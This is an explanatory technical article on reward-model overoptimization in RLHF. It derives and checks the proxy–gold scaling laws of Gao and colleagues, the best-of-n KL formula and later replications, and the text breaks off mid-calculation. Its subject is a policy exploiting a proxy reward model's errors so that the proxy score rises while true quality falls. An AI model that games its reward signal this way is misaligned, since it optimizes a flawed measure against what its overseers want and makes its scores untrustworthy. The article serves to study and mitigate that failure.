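# Deriving reward-overoptimization curves and checking them against fitted proxy–gold scaling laws

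## Gold reward, proxy reward and distance from the starting model

Reward overoptimization occurs when training a language model to score higher on a reward model makes its answers worse, which happens past some point in training. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these preferences into a training signal. The method became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one component of today's post-training, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

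### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give a clear early example of the recipe. They showed paid labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, attached an output layer that returns one number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

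$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A summary that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the labeler chose the summary that scored two points higher, and 2.13 if the labeler chose the other one. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding five to every score changes neither, and researchers have to fix the zero by convention.

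The labels are noisy. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers on about 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on about 73%. A reward model trained on a finite number of these labels will misjudge some responses.

Developers then optimize against the reward model, starting from the reference policy, which is the language model before optimization, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The simplest method is best-of-n: draw n responses from the reference policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts them to make high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the new model gave a response more probability than the reference policy had. They wanted to stop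 the model from producing only one kind of answer and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model had seen in training, since no training data constrains the scores of very different summaries.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

The proxy reward is the score that the optimizer maximizes. Tracking how it diverges from real quality requires measuring real quality at many stages of optimization, precisely enough to detect small differences. With human judges, that takes a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. They then used this model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They set the zero of every reward model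 at the reference policy's average score, so a positive gold reward means an improvement on the starting point.

Researchers still use this setup. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Theoretical work tends to use "gold" more strictly. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), a gold reward is one that perfectly reflects user preferences. A gold model in the first sense can be wrong about what people want, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their setup. They recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The labels were at fault in that case, and an experiment that treats its labels as the truth cannot detect such a problem. They add that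 different reward models correlate substantially with one another, which is another reason curves measured between two networks might not carry over to people.

The synthetic setup gives an exact value for the reward error, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward for the same response. A response with a proxy reward of 1.9 and a gold reward of 0.4 has an error of 1.5. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) bases its theory on splitting the proxy reward into gold reward plus error, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) calls this error "rent". A high proxy reward can come from either part, so optimizing the proxy selects for a mixture of gold reward and error that depends on how the two are distributed.

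### The rise and the fall

At the start of optimization, the proxy reward and the gold reward rise together. The gold reward then rises more slowly, peaks and declines, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimization, in the strict sense, is the range beyond the peak, where more optimization raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues offer a plausible thought experiment about answer length. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons. A reward model could then learn that longer is better without limit. Selecting for its score would help at first, because the answers had been too short, but would stop helping once they were long enough.

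Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the model gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure. Gao and colleagues see the two as more closely related. They count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this case, the measure is the score on a finite sample.

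### KL divergence and d

To draw the rise and fall as a curve one needs a horizontal axis, some number for how much optimization has taken place. Training steps will not do, since best-of-n has none. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy π from the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

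The KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the log ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy. An optimizer raises the probability of A to 0.9 and lowers that of B to 0.1. The log ratios are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B, so the KL divergence is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511 nats. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so the term "KL distance", which many papers use, is loose.

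Suppose the optimizer draws responses from the reference policy until one lands in some chosen set, and keeps that one. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the set's probability (OpenAI, *Measuring Goodhart's law*), so it grows slowly as the set becomes rarer. It is 4.6 nats if the set is the best 1% of responses and 13.8 nats if it is the best one in a million.

Gao and colleagues plotted their curves against d, the square root of the KL divergence, reasoning that KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The two-response example shows why this is convenient. If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the expected reward is the probability of A.

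| Probability of A | Gain in expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.142 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.287 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.607 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.833 |

From the second row to the third, the gain and d both double, while the KL divergence quadruples. So reward plotted against d is nearly a straight line close to the starting point, and the interesting part is how the curve bends away from that line.

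Reinforcement learning with a suitable KL penalty would also produce the 0.9 row if it reached its exact optimum. That optimum is the tilted policy, which Mroueh (2024) writes out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. It multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of a constant times its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here a constant of 2.2 turns even odds into nine to one, and a weaker penalty means a larger constant.

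One weakness of d as a measure of optimization is that it reflects every change in the policy, including changes that affect neither reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

### Light and heavy tails

Optimization favors responses with unusually high proxy reward, so theories of overoptimization depend on how common extreme values are. The upper tail of a distribution, the probability of exceeding x as x gets large, describes how common they are.

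A sub-Gaussian quantity has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a stated variance parameter σ². The normal distribution, familiar from measurement errors, is the standard case. Mroueh uses the usual formal condition, that for every real λ

$$\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda (X-\mathbb{E}X)} \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

A quantity is light-tailed if its upper tail shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. This class is wider than the sub-Gaussian class because it also includes the exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. The textbook example is the Pareto distribution, which economists fit to large incomes.

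A standard normal variable exceeds 5 with probability 0.0000003, an exponential variable with mean 1 does so with probability 0.0067, and a Pareto variable whose tail is 1/x³ does so with probability 0.008. The last two probabilities are close at 5, but at 10 the exponential probability has fallen by a factor of about 150 and the Pareto probability by a factor of 8, while the normal probability is below 10⁻²³. A modest sample of rewards falls mostly in the region where the classes are hard to tell apart.

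*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the tail classes on one scale. It bounds the probability that a value exceeds t by 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the units and θ sets how heavy the tail can be. Tails are sub-Gaussian when θ is 2 and exponential when θ is 1, and they can be heavy when θ is below 1. A Pareto tail is too heavy to satisfy this bound for any positive θ.

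A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call rewards heavy-tailed when they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range they cover. Which quantity has the tail also matters. Mroueh assumes sub-Gaussian tails for the reward under the reference policy, whereas the central results of Kwa and colleagues depend on the tail of the reward error. If that tail is heavy, responses with enormous error are not extremely rare, and a policy can shift a little probability onto them with only a small increase in KL divergence.

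### Fitted curves, derived curves and bounds

Papers on overoptimization present three kinds of formulas in much the same notation, so readers can easily attribute results about one kind to another.

A fitted curve is a formula chosen because it matches data. Gao and colleagues tried fitting various formulas to their measurements and kept two, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning, each with two coefficients. Such a formula can predict new measurements accurately without explaining why the curve has that shape.

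Suppose we derive the curve by assuming that the reward error is independent of the gold reward and that both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward then rises in fixed proportion to the proxy reward. If the error and the gold reward have equal variances, it rises half as much as the proxy reward. This curve never turns down but the measured one does, so at least one of the assumptions is false in the experiments. A poor fit would not have shown this, because a fitted curve isn't derived from such assumptions.

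Mroueh proves that if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no policy can raise its expected value by more than σ√2 · d. In the two-response example, σ is 0.5, so the bound is about 0.71d. The actual gain is 0.1 at d = 0.142, just under the bound of 0.1003, and 0.5 at d = 0.833, where the bound is 0.589. The bound is a straight line in d, which resembles the early part of the measured curves, and Mroueh accordingly describes the empirical scaling laws as information-theoretic upper bounds. That description is reasonable for the proxy reward. For the gold reward, the bound leaves most of the curve's shape undetermined, because a curve that rises and then falls can satisfy it, and so can one that stays at zero.

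The question is which assumptions about reward error produce the measured rise, turning point and fall in gold reward. Gold reward is proxy reward minus reward error. Past the turning point, average gold reward falls while average proxy reward rises, so average error must be growing faster than average proxy reward.

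## Measuring the gold-reward curve and fitting a formula to it

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what is now the standard curve for testing theories of the reward error. Their experiments also produced the two formulas that later papers try to derive.

### The experiment

Gao and colleagues used the prompts and models of InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow written instructions. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already trained on example answers written by people. The researchers always marked the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair of the policy's answers as the preferred one, so the labels contain none of the disagreement found among human labelers. They also tried drawing the labels at random, but this gave noisier results.

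The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way, held out a tenth of them for validation, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two smaller proxies because these did little better than chance and did not follow the trend.

Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, so their curves follow a policy through training as it moves away from the reference policy. The tilted policy, however, is the end point of a run with a penalty. In a separate experiment with various penalties, the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so a penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. That would make it reasonable to compare curves derived for the tilted policy with the measured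 ones, though Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

For best-of-n, they used an estimator from OpenAI's earlier WebGPT project that gets the whole curve from one pool of responses per prompt. Suppose the pool holds four responses and n is 2. Of the six possible pairs, the response with the highest proxy reward wins three, the next wins two and the third wins one. The estimate for best-of-2 is then the average of their gold rewards with weights 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. In general, with N responses sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward, the i-th gets the weight

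$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

This uses data far more efficiently than drawing a fresh sample for every n. However, neighboring points on the curve have correlated errors, and when n equals the pool size, the estimate uses only one response per prompt.

To put the scores on common scales after the experiments, Gao and colleagues divided the gold reward by its standard deviation, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the reference policy's average. They also rescaled each proxy so that its predicted preference probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible. Rescaling doesn't change which response has the highest proxy reward, so it doesn't affect best-of-n, and they expected it to have almost no effect on reinforcement learning.

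### Two formulas

The formulas that fitted the gold reward were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first formula is quadratic in d, and the second replaces one factor of d in the quadratic term with log d. Both start at zero, and the values of α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. In terms of KL divergence, the quadratic formula is α√KL − β·KL, a gain that grows like the square root of the KL divergence minus a loss proportional to it.

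Completing the square shows where the quadratic formula peaks:

$$d(\alpha-\beta d) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta} - \beta\left(d-\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at d = α/β.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 4 nats corresponds to n of about 147. The gold reward returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million responses per prompt.

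The peak is very flat in n. In this example, any n from 29 to about 1,080 gives at least 95% of the maximum. An experiment can therefore measure the peak's height quite well but its location only roughly.

Gao and colleagues also plot the maximum best-of-n gold reward predicted for each proxy, but the caption mistakenly gives the formula for this maximum as α/2β, which is the value of d at the peak. In the example, α/2β is 2, while the maximum reward is 1. Doubling the scale of the gold reward doubles both α and β and leaves α/2β unchanged, so α/2β can't be an amount of reward. It is unclear from the caption whether the plotted values contain the same mistake, so anyone who needs the peak heights should recompute them as α²/4β.

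For the reinforcement learning formula, the slope is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero puts the turning point at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1},$$

where the gold reward is β times that d. The curve returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.72 times as far out as the peak.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25 again, this peak is at d ≈ 20, or about 403 nats, and its height is 5. This differs so much from the quadratic result because the coefficients mean different things in the two formulas. In the quadratic formula, α is the slope at the origin, while in the logarithmic one it is the gold reward at d = 1, where log d = 0.

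The logarithmic formula also makes the peak much more sensitive to the coefficients. If α/β rises by a tenth, from 4 to 4.4, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 nats to 4.8, but the reinforcement learning peak moves from 403 nats to about 898. If the data stop before the peak, a fit can match the measured points closely and still predict the peak badly.

The ratio of the KL divergence at the zero crossing to that at the peak doesn't depend on the coefficients. It is 4 for the quadratic formula and about 7.4 for the logarithmic formula. Running an optimizer until the gold reward returns to its starting value would therefore test the shape of the curve directly.

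### The advance prediction and the rejected formulas

Gao and colleagues chose the quadratic formula when they had best-of-n data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then extended the data to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new points well. They therefore could not have picked the formula to suit the new points. They also tested the reinforcement learning formula by extrapolation, fitting the coefficients at low KL divergence and checking the fit at higher values, but they don't describe that as an advance prediction.

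A 60-fold increase in n is only a 30% increase in d, from 2.43 to 3.16, so the extrapolation is short. The test is still somewhat informative because the two formulas give different predictions in this range. The table compares the running example with a logarithmic curve that has the same peak (α ≈ 0.85, β = 0.5).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Quadratic formula | Logarithmic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
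| about 6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.61 |

The curves differ by 0.03 at n = 1,000, which a noisy experiment could easily miss, and by 0.2 at n = 60,000. The advance prediction is therefore decent evidence for the shape of the early decline but no evidence for the zero crossing, which lies well beyond the data in this example.

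The reinforcement learning formula's slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues say the formula probably does not hold there. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, the formula must fail there, because Mroueh's bound limits the gain to a fixed multiple of d, while the formula's gain per unit of d grows without limit as d shrinks.

They tried to repair this in two ways. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope of α at the origin, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient. The other candidate was a power law,

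$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma}),$$

which also has a finite slope at the origin and a third coefficient, γ. The best fits had a small γ, and in that case the power law is nearly the logarithmic formula again, because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ approaches zero.

Although it was rejected, the power law is useful because it connects the two published formulas. It is exactly the quadratic formula at γ = 1, and it approaches the other formula as γ approaches 0. The ratio of the zero crossing to the peak is (1 + γ)^(1/γ), which rises from 2 toward e as γ falls from 1 toward 0. A single theory of both curves has to explain why best-of-n data sit near γ = 1 and reinforcement learning data sit near γ = 0.

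The difference may come partly from plotting against KL divergence, since reinforcement learning uses much more of it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and reached a higher peak gold reward.

### How the coefficients change with model size and data

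The formulas are more useful because the coefficients for different proxies are related. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a training set of 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for all proxies and vary only β. In both cases β fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies lost less gold reward to overoptimization.

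In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, so fitted curves that share an α all pass through the same point at 1 nat and diverge from there. Suppose α is 1 and a larger proxy lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4. The turning point moves from 7.4 nats to 20, and the peak rises from 1.4 to 1.8. Below 1 nat the predicted order reverses, and the smallest proxies give the highest gold reward. This reversal is almost certainly an artifact, because the formula breaks down near the origin.

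The logarithmic trend can't continue forever either. If β kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters, it would reach zero at some finite size, and the formula would then have no turning point. The largest proxy in the experiment was half the size of the gold model, which supplies the labels, so there is no data on whether the trend holds for proxies as large as the gold model.

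Training on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β did not vary as smoothly with the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to the validation loss of 0.693 that guessing gives. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered the loss from 0.686 to 0.684 and did not change the gold reward. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially higher gold rewards. Aouad and colleagues later proposed an explicit law for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons.

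Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the idea that the turning point depends mainly on the proxy.

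### Proxy scores and single prompts

Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. The best-of-n proxy curve is nearly a straight line in d but bends slightly, and a straight-line fit worked badly. When they used the gold-reward formulas instead, β came out much lower, and the fits underestimated the proxy reward at high KL divergence.

Most derivations start from the reward error, which has no reliable formula because only one of the two rewards has one.

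It also weakens Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the coefficients. They treat the proxy reward as roughly linear in d and attribute the difference between its slope and α to noise-like errors that are independent of the gold reward. They attribute β mostly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike those in its training data. This reading is plausible for best-of-n, although it relies on the linear proxy curve, which fitted badly. It is harder to defend for reinforcement learning, where α is the gold reward at one unit of d. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would change the ratio of α to β without changing the policies.

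The curves are also averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look nothing like them. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy. These are some of the answers that best-of-n selected:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
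| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold reward rises, falls and then rises again. The right answer is selected at n = 10, but by n = 30 a sample with a higher proxy score has replaced it. The last row shows that the gold model is flawed too, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. A smooth hump appears only after averaging over many such sequences, so a theory of the average curve doesn't have to predict the curve for a particular prompt.

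### Measurements with other models

Gao and colleagues' main results all come from one family of private models and one set of prompts, though they mention that results with WebGPT looked similar. The first question for later work was whether the hump in the gold-reward curve would appear in other setups.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with public models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for learning from human feedback, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which takes best-of-n to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The trends with proxy size and data size resembled the original ones, but Coste and colleagues compared the curves by eye and did not refit the formula.

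In the replication, the best-of-n decline was hard to see at all with clean labels. The replication plots therefore use data with 25% of the labels flipped to make the decline visible, which is also closer to the disagreement among human labelers. The original experiment used clean labels, and its gold reward did decline. So the position of the turning point does not transfer between setups, even when the gold models are similar in size and the KL range is nearly the same.

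For PPO, Coste and colleagues cut most of their plots at an estimated KL divergence of 150, but the true value there may be much smaller. They estimated KL divergence as half the average squared log ratio, which is a good approximation when the two policies are close together but can be a large overestimate when they aren't. If the formula applies to whole responses, as they write it, an estimate of 150 means a true KL divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. Turning points read off these plots are therefore not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

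Coste and colleagues mainly aimed to prevent the decline. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, best-of-n showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, even with noisy labels. Optimizing the plain average did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it.

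When PPO optimized the plain average of the five proxies' scores, the variance among those scores grew to two to three times its starting value. The policy was therefore moving toward responses on which the proxies disagreed. Since the proxies had identical training data, at least part of the error on those responses must come from random variation between training runs. An error shared by all five proxies would not make them disagree, and neither method could remove it.

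*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same hump under PPO with another public model family, OPT, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The hump is thus well replicated, but that doesn't mean the formulas are.

### Repeated rounds of training

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict what would happen if developers collected new comparisons and trained a new proxy several times along the way. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the distances add up, and α and β stay the same in every round. The total gold reward is then

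$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

The extra reward from repeated training is βd log k, which is 0.69βd for two rounds, 1.10βd for three and 1.39βd for four. It grows without limit as k increases because the slope is infinite at the origin, and more rounds keep each round on the steep initial part of the curve. Under the same assumptions, the quadratic formula gives a total reward of d(α − βd/k), which never exceeds αd. Gao and colleagues therefore say that their result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

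In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds, again with AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats. Later rounds avoided this collapse when each started again from the original policy, and the best results came from training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far. The improvement became small after the third round, which loosely resembles logarithmic growth.

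The version in which each round continued from the previous round's policy most closely matches the assumption of additive distances, and it did worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. This result does not cleanly refute the formula, which assumes k short rounds, because Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length, far enough to overoptimize. It shows that new comparisons do not return an overoptimized policy to the steep part of the curve. Wolf and colleagues did not fit either formula to their data.

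### Fitting the formula without a reward model

The most direct refit comes from methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, treating a multiple of the log ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities as an implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with three such methods, using seven penalty strengths to vary the KL divergence. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

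Win rates rose and then fell for all three methods, though the largest model showed little or no decline with one of them. Many runs peaked after a quarter of the training data. Their decline therefore began before the model had seen any comparison twice, so repeated passes over the data cannot have caused it.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. In these methods one network serves as both policy and reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller proxy, and Gao and colleagues had found that smaller proxies have a larger β. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

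Rafailov and colleagues then fitted d(α − β log d) to the win rates, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Its typical error was half that of a formula quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a formula quadratic in d. These results support using d as the horizontal axis but don't show which of the two original formulas is better. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Two curves with the same peak can easily lie closer together than that. A win rate must also stay between 0 and 1, whereas both formulas eventually fall without limit, so at best they describe part of the curve.

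The logarithmic formula seems to fit on other horizontal axes too. Rafailov and colleagues fitted it to win rates plotted against the square root of the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, and the pattern was much the same. *RePO* (2025), which introduces another method for training directly on comparisons, redefines d as the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses and reports an accurate fit to GPT-4 win rates. If a two-coefficient formula describes a hump on three different axes, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. A derivation of the logarithmic formula therefore needs more specific support, such as a prediction of how the coefficients change.

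*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold reward against recorded KL values for several policy and reward model sizes, but explicitly does not present the result as a fitted KL law. Some of the recorded values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

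## Computing KL divergence for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning

Both fitted formulas use d as the horizontal axis. For best-of-n, researchers calculate the KL divergence from n alone, but for a trained policy they have to estimate it from samples. Part of the difference between the two fitted shapes could therefore come from how the KL divergence was obtained.

### The formula for distinct responses

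We assume that, for a given prompt, no two responses have the same proxy reward and each response is very improbable. A response's rank u is the probability that a fresh draw from the reference policy has a lower proxy reward. Under the reference policy, u is uniform on [0, 1] for any reward model.

Best-of-n keeps the largest of n independent uniform ranks. The largest is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is the derivative, nuⁿ⁻¹. The reference density is 1 everywhere, so nuⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one at rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio under best-of-n. The logarithm equals log n + (n − 1) log u, and integration by parts shows that log u averages −1/n when best-of-n picks the rank. The KL divergence is therefore

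$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Sampling only from the top 1/n of responses would give a KL divergence of log n nats. Best-of-n gives almost one nat less because, for large n, the response it selects falls outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 499 |
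| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 29,999 |

The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the probability ratio under the reference policy, using Mroueh's formula (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the chi-squared divergence grows by a factor of 60 and the KL divergence by a factor of 1.7. How far best-of-n seems to move from the reference policy therefore depends heavily on the choice of divergence.

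The KL formula for best-of-n depends only on n, not on the reward model, the language model or the prompt. The horizontal axis of a best-of-n plot is therefore n on a different scale, and the quadratic fit describes how gold reward changes with n. The advance prediction that Gao and colleagues made for n = 60,000 would still hold after any correction to the KL values. A correction matters for comparing the curve with a derivation in nats or with a curve from reinforcement learning.

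### Repeated responses and tied scores

The formula is exact only under the assumptions above. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample to equality has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 10, the true KL divergence is 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.403. As n grows, the true value approaches log 2 ≈ 0.693, but the formula's value grows without limit.

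The error arises because a response with reference probability p occupies a whole interval of ranks of length p. The density nuⁿ⁻¹ is higher at the top of that interval than at the bottom, and the formula counts this difference as a change in the policy even though the whole interval represents the same response.

Mroueh's proof of the bound shows when equality holds. Any reward distribution can be produced by applying a non-decreasing function to a standard exponential variable. Because the function preserves order, the best of n rewards is the same function applied to the largest of n exponentials. The KL divergence between the largest exponential and a single one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the KL divergence between them, and a one-to-one function leaves it unchanged. Equality therefore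 holds if each response has its own reward, there are infinitely many responses, and the distribution function of the reward is continuous and strictly increasing. Mroueh also extends the bound to tied scores, provided that the reward alone determines how responses are distributed among the ties, both before and after selection.

A model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so the formula always overstates the best-of-n KL divergence for n above 1. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the reference policy are identical. This bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if that probability is below about one in 20 million at n = 1,000, or one in 72 billion at n = 60,000. Long answers can easily meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't.

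The KL divergence of best-of-n also can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the highest-scoring response's probability under the reference model. For p = 0.01, this limit is 4.6 nats, and the formula exceeds it before n = 1,000. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model, Beirami and colleagues found the formula noticeably too high by n = 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" They had picked the prompts by hand and used rewards that favor likely or short answers, so these tests don't show how large the error usually is.

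They also propose a better estimate, which needs only the reference probability ε of the selected response:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

For very small nε this reduces to the usual formula, and for large nε it approaches log(1/ε). In the two-response example with n = 10, it gives 0.687 nats, while the true value is 0.685. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average over selected responses is never below the true KL divergence. They have no proof, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials.

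### How an overstated KL divergence changes a fit

Suppose the reference policy gives nearly the same answer every time on a fifth of the prompts. Best-of-n barely changes the policy there, so the true average KL divergence is about 80% of what the formula gives. Take the earlier example of a quadratic fit with α = 1 and β = 0.25, which peaks at 4 nats. In true nats the peak is at 3.2, and the coefficients are

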